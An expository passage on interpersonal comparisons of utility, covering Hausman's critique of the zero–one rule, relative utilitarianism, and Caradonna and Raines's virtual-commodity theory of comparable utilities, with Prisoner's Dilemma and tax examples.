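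Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities measure the distances between outcomes as well as ranking them, but these distances don't let us compare people if the scale has no top or bottom, because everyone is then infinitely far from both ends. If the scale has both, we can work out what fraction of the way up each person is. Hausman thinks this is the only correct comparison. His reason is that Adam and Eve have nothing they want when each is at the bottom of their own ranking, so neither can have more of what they want than the other. This argument doesn't depend on fairness.

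He also considers what happens if people's preferences change. Suppose Adam and Eve are both at the top of their rankings, and somebody claims that Adam is better off. Eve's preferences then change to match Adam's, and she is still at the top. On the preference view, she is exactly as well off as before, since she had everything she wanted and still does. But she now has the same preferences as Adam and satisfies them equally well, so she must be as well off as he is. The claim that Adam was better off therefore implies that Eve's well-being both changed and stayed the same.

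It is easier to accept that Adam and Eve are equal at the bottom of their preference rankings than at the top, because one of them may have more to gain. Hausman can answer that nothing in their preferences corresponds to such a difference. Anyone who thinks that Eve has more to gain because she cares more intensely about everything is relying on something other than her position in her ranking.

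That reply helps his larger argument, because he doesn't think we should accept the comparisons the rule gives us. Suppose Adam can imagine nothing better than a cottage and lives in one, while Eve lives in a large house and dreams of a palace. The rule puts him at 1 and her lower down. Hausman concedes that people who are good at imagining bliss come out worse off, and people who are good at imagining misery come out better off. A reader of an online summary of his paper objected that a bacterium's rise from its worst state to its best would count for as much as a human being's. (Another replied that this follows only if bacteria have preferences that matter morally.)

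Earlier critics, including Hammond, Sen and Rawls, had used such cases against the zero–one rule, but Hausman uses them against the view that well-being is getting what we prefer. He argues that if this view forces us to use a rule whose comparisons are morally unacceptable, and morality can't do without comparisons, then well-being must be something else. Counting only informed or rational preferences removes some extravagant wishes, but he thinks the rule is still implausible.

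Ruth Weintraub (1996), in a reply also titled *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, rejects his arguments that the rule is the only candidate. She adds that if a view of well-being must support ethically acceptable comparisons, other plausible views will fail too.

Hausman's rule is hard to apply to a game because his scale covers everything a person has ever conceived of, while a payoff table lists only the outcomes of one game. Scaling the payoffs in the table from 0 to 1 is a different rule, which his argument does not support.

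### Equal claims

Economists who favour the zero–one rule usually defend it as a way of treating people equally. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) gave that name to the policy of putting everyone on a zero–one scale and adding up the scores. They proved that it is the only policy that satisfies a weakened version of Arrow's conditions. The main change drops his demand that society ignore how strongly people prefer one option to another. To know that Adam prefers chowder to tomato soup more strongly than Eve prefers the reverse, we have to know how each of them compares the soups with other things, so Arrow's independence condition must be dropped.

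Their other conditions include a weak requirement that society respond to individual preferences and an intricate form of continuity. Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, report that without continuity, a person's weight could depend on how many others share their preferences. They give a simpler derivation of their own. Suppose a planner raises Eve's chance of her best outcome by 1 percentage point and lowers her chance of her worst by the same amount. How much must the planner do the reverse to Adam for the two changes to cancel out? Börgers and Choo place three conditions on this rate, in addition to the Pareto principle:

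- It depends only on Adam's and Eve's preferences, so the planner can't give Eve extra weight for being in a minority.
- It stays the same when people change their minds only about redundant options, which everyone considers equivalent to some lottery over the others. If enough different preferences are possible, this prevents the planner from giving people less weight because they have bad taste.
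- It treats everyone alike.

The rate must then always be one for one. The proof requires at least three people and more than six times as many options as people. Börgers and Choo find this reasonable, since there are probably far more possible income tax codes than Americans.

Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and relative utilitarianism*, add only one condition to Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, by which the planner maximises w_A · û_A + w_E · û_E plus similar terms for everyone else. Suppose a change raises Adam's score by 0.2 and lowers Eve's by 0.2, and nobody else cares. The new condition requires an impartial planner to be indifferent to the change. So 0.2w_A − 0.2w_E = 0, and the weights are equal.

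The proof is short because the result depends mostly on the decision to measure strength of preference by û. Karni and Weymark call this decision a normative judgement. They say that it treats people "as if they all have the same capacities" for well-being "even if they do not", and cite Robbins in support. They think it implausible that an objective measure of well-being, if one existed, would match the zero–one scale.

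Range voting uses the same scale. Each voter gives every candidate a score between 0 and 1, and the candidate with the highest total wins. The limits on the scores give each voter an equal say, but they don't imply that the result matters equally to every voter.

Suppose the nurse with one dose of morphine finds that relief would raise each patient's score by 0.1, but Eve in fact feels everything twice as intensely as Adam. Relative utilitarianism is indifferent between them. As a way of settling equal claims this is defensible. As a way of finding out who would benefit more, it gets the answer wrong. (If the nurse took the scale from this one decision, with relief as each patient's best outcome and pain as the worst, she would be indifferent even if Adam had only a headache.)

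### An outside thing

We can calibrate Celsius and Fahrenheit thermometers against each other by putting both in the same boiling water, rather than by assuming that every room has the same range of temperatures. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa complained in their 1957 textbook that for utility there seems to be no such "outside thing" that both people can measure. Caradonna and Raines (2026) quote this remark in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* before presenting a theory meant to supply one.

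They begin with a good that everybody values linearly. Suppose Adam and Eve are planning a holiday together. Both value each extra day equally, however long the holiday already is. Adam likes hot places and Eve likes cool ones, so for a holiday of d days at a temperature of w degrees,

u_A = d + 0.4w and u_E = d − 0.3w.

One more day adds 1 to both utilities, whatever the weather, so we can measure both people's gains and losses in days of holiday. Going somewhere 10 degrees warmer is as good for Adam as gaining 4 days and as bad for Eve as losing 3, so the total goes up by 1. The temperature term in each formula could be any function of w, because only the extra day serves as the yardstick.

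Caradonna and Raines generalise the extra day to any systematic way of changing outcomes. Let φₜ(x) be the outcome x with t units of the change added. Adding nothing must leave x as it is, and adding t units and then t′ more must be the same as adding t + t′ at once. They call such a change a *virtual commodity*. It could be a proportional increase in everything people consume, or a shift of probability from bad prizes to good ones. It is a unit for a utility function u if

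u(φₜ(x)) = u(x) + t

wherever the change is possible. Several people's utilities are *interpersonally comparable* if one virtual commodity is a unit for all of them.

Their first theorem is about one person. A virtual commodity can serve as Adam's yardstick if adding the same amount to two outcomes never changes which he prefers, and adding more always makes an outcome better for him. Every such yardstick is the unit of some utility function that ranks outcomes as he does, and every smooth utility function for him has such a yardstick. Two utility functions u and v for the same preferences share a yardstick only if v = u + k for some constant k. So choosing a yardstick fixes Adam's scale except for its zero.

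The second theorem tells a planner what to do with comparable utilities. Suppose the planner compares people's gains and losses but not their levels, treats everyone alike, respects the Pareto principle, and ranks any two outcomes by the utilities people get from those two alone. Then the planner must prefer x to y exactly when

Σuᵢ(x) > Σuᵢ(y).

Arrow said in an interview that he had no objection to adding up utilities if there was something to add. The theorem is a reply to him, though similar results were already known for planners who assume that people's gains are comparable. Caradonna and Raines try to specify when that assumption is justified.

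Their third theorem gives the test. The gradient of a person's utility, ∇uᵢ(x), lists how fast it rises as each feature of the outcome increases. For the holiday, Adam's gradient is (1, 0.4) and Eve's is (1, −0.3). Subject to a technical condition, the utilities are comparable if and only if, at every outcome x,

0 ∉ Aff{∇u₁(x), …, ∇uₛ(x)}.

Here s is the number of people, and Aff is the affine hull, the set of all combinations of the gradients whose weights add up to 1, with negative weights allowed. A common unit requires a direction of change, f, in which everyone's utility rises at a rate of 1, so that f · ∇uᵢ = 1 for each person. If a combination in the affine hull were zero, taking its dot product with f would give 0 = 1.

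### Two players

The test is easy to apply for two players. The affine hull of two different gradients is the line through them, which passes through zero only if one gradient is a multiple of the other.

If Adam and Eve have directly opposed interests, each gradient is a negative multiple of the other, so the test fails on every scale. Even without the theorem, it is clear that nothing could serve as a common yardstick, because no change benefits them both. This is awkward because a planner especially needs a comparison when deciding between two people with opposed interests.

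If Adam and Eve have the same preferences, their utilities pass the test only if they differ by at most an added constant. Doubling Eve's numbers alone would make them fail. So in this case the theory gives a rate of one for one, provided we use the same utility function for both, and it would do so even if Eve cared twice as intensely as Adam about everything.

In most games the players' interests are partly opposed and partly shared, and neither gradient is a multiple of the other. Such games pass the test, and they still pass it if we multiply Eve's utilities by any positive number, because this changes the length of her gradient but not its direction. Stretching some parts of her scale more than others doesn't change the result either, as long as the outcomes she prefers still get higher numbers.

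The Prisoner's Dilemma shows how this works. Treat the lotteries over its four outcomes as the things the players have preferences about. A yardstick can then be a shift of probability away from "both hawk", where each gets 1. Here are two that both players would welcome:

| Probability moves from "both hawk" to | Adam's gain | Eve's gain | Adam's utils that one of Eve's is worth | Outcome with the largest total |
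|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Both dove" | 1 | 1 | 1 | Both play dove |
| A lottery: ⅔ "both dove", ⅓ "only Adam plays hawk" | 4/3 | 1/3 | 4 | Only Eve plays hawk |

The gains are for moving all the probability, and smaller shifts give proportionally smaller gains. If a shift is to count as the same gain for both players, we have to weight each player's utils by

1 / (utils that player gains from the shift).

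The second yardstick gives Adam a weight of 3/4 and Eve a weight of 3, so one of Eve's utils counts as much as four of Adam's. Measured in Adam's utils, the total is then 2 + 4 × 2 = 10 when both play dove, and 0 + 4 × 3 = 12 when Eve exploits Adam. We can get any positive exchange rate between their utils by choosing a different lottery. The more a yardstick benefits Adam relative to Eve, the more Eve's utils count, because her smaller gain needs more weight to equal his.

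Caradonna and Raines recognise that many yardsticks may be available, and say that choosing among them requires further economic or normative considerations. For two players with partly shared interests, the choice must rest entirely on those considerations.

### Many people, few sums

Larger groups restrict the choice much more. Caradonna and Raines consider lotteries over a fixed list of money prizes. Everyone prefers more money, so everyone has the same best and worst prize. If there are at least as many people as prizes and their preferences are varied enough, there are only two basic kinds of common unit, along with mixtures of the two.

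One kind of yardstick shifts probability between prizes in a fixed direction, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma table. The comparable utilities are then ordinary von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, and the planner maximises a weighted sum of them, as in Harsanyi's theorem. The weights depend on the direction. If probability moves from the worst prize to the best, everyone's scale has the same length, and the result is relative utilitarianism.

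The other kind raises the chances of every prize except the worst in the same proportion, and lowers the chance of the worst to match. Doubling those chances doubles everyone's expected gain over the worst prize, so it adds log 2 to the logarithm of each person's gain. These logarithms are the comparable utilities. Adding them is equivalent to multiplying the gains, so the planner maximises Nash's product, with the worst prize in place of the failure to agree.

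Mixtures of the two give utilities of the form

uᵢ = (1/a) · ln(a · vᵢ + bᵢ),

apart from a constant. Here vᵢ is person i's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, counted from the worst prize and suitably scaled, and the numbers a and bᵢ describe the yardstick. If every bᵢ is 0, we get Nash's product, and as a shrinks towards 0 we approach a weighted sum. No other sums are possible in such a group. This is a surprising connection between rules that economists had derived from quite different axioms. It also gives Harsanyi a partial answer to the charge that his choice of utilities was arbitrary, though Nash's product passes the same test.

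With enough people, the test can also rule out sums that economists actually use. In another of Caradonna and Raines's examples, three households buy two goods, and a government can raise the same revenue by increasing the price of either. One common method measures each household's utility by the money it would need, at fixed reference prices, to be as well off as it is. On this measure, the total loss is 1.55 if the first good becomes dearer and 1.31 if the second does, so the government should tax the second. But the three gradients at one point satisfy

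6∇m₁ − 9∇m₂ + 4∇m₃ = 0,

and 6 − 9 + 4 = 1, so the money measures have no common unit. Caradonna and Raines instead use a proportional increase in both goods as the yardstick. The losses are then 0.65 and 0.88, and the government should tax the first good.

The test justifies rejecting the first sum, but the choice of yardstick explains much of the second result. One household has twice as much to spend as each of the others, and spends 80 per cent of it on the first good. If 1 per cent more of everything counts as the same gain for every household, a dollar lost by the richer household counts half as much as a dollar lost by one of the others. Many people would accept that weighting, but it depends on a view about rich and poor that is not part of any household's preferences.

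Caradonna and Raines aim to show when a planner can consistently treat people's gains as amounts of the same thing. They write that theirs is "not a positive theory of utility" and don't claim that comparable utilities reflect what people actually feel. Boiling water can calibrate two thermometers because it is equally hot in both rooms. But an extra day of holiday adds 1 to both Adam's and Eve's utility because we chose their scales that way, and Adam may still enjoy the day far more than Eve does.
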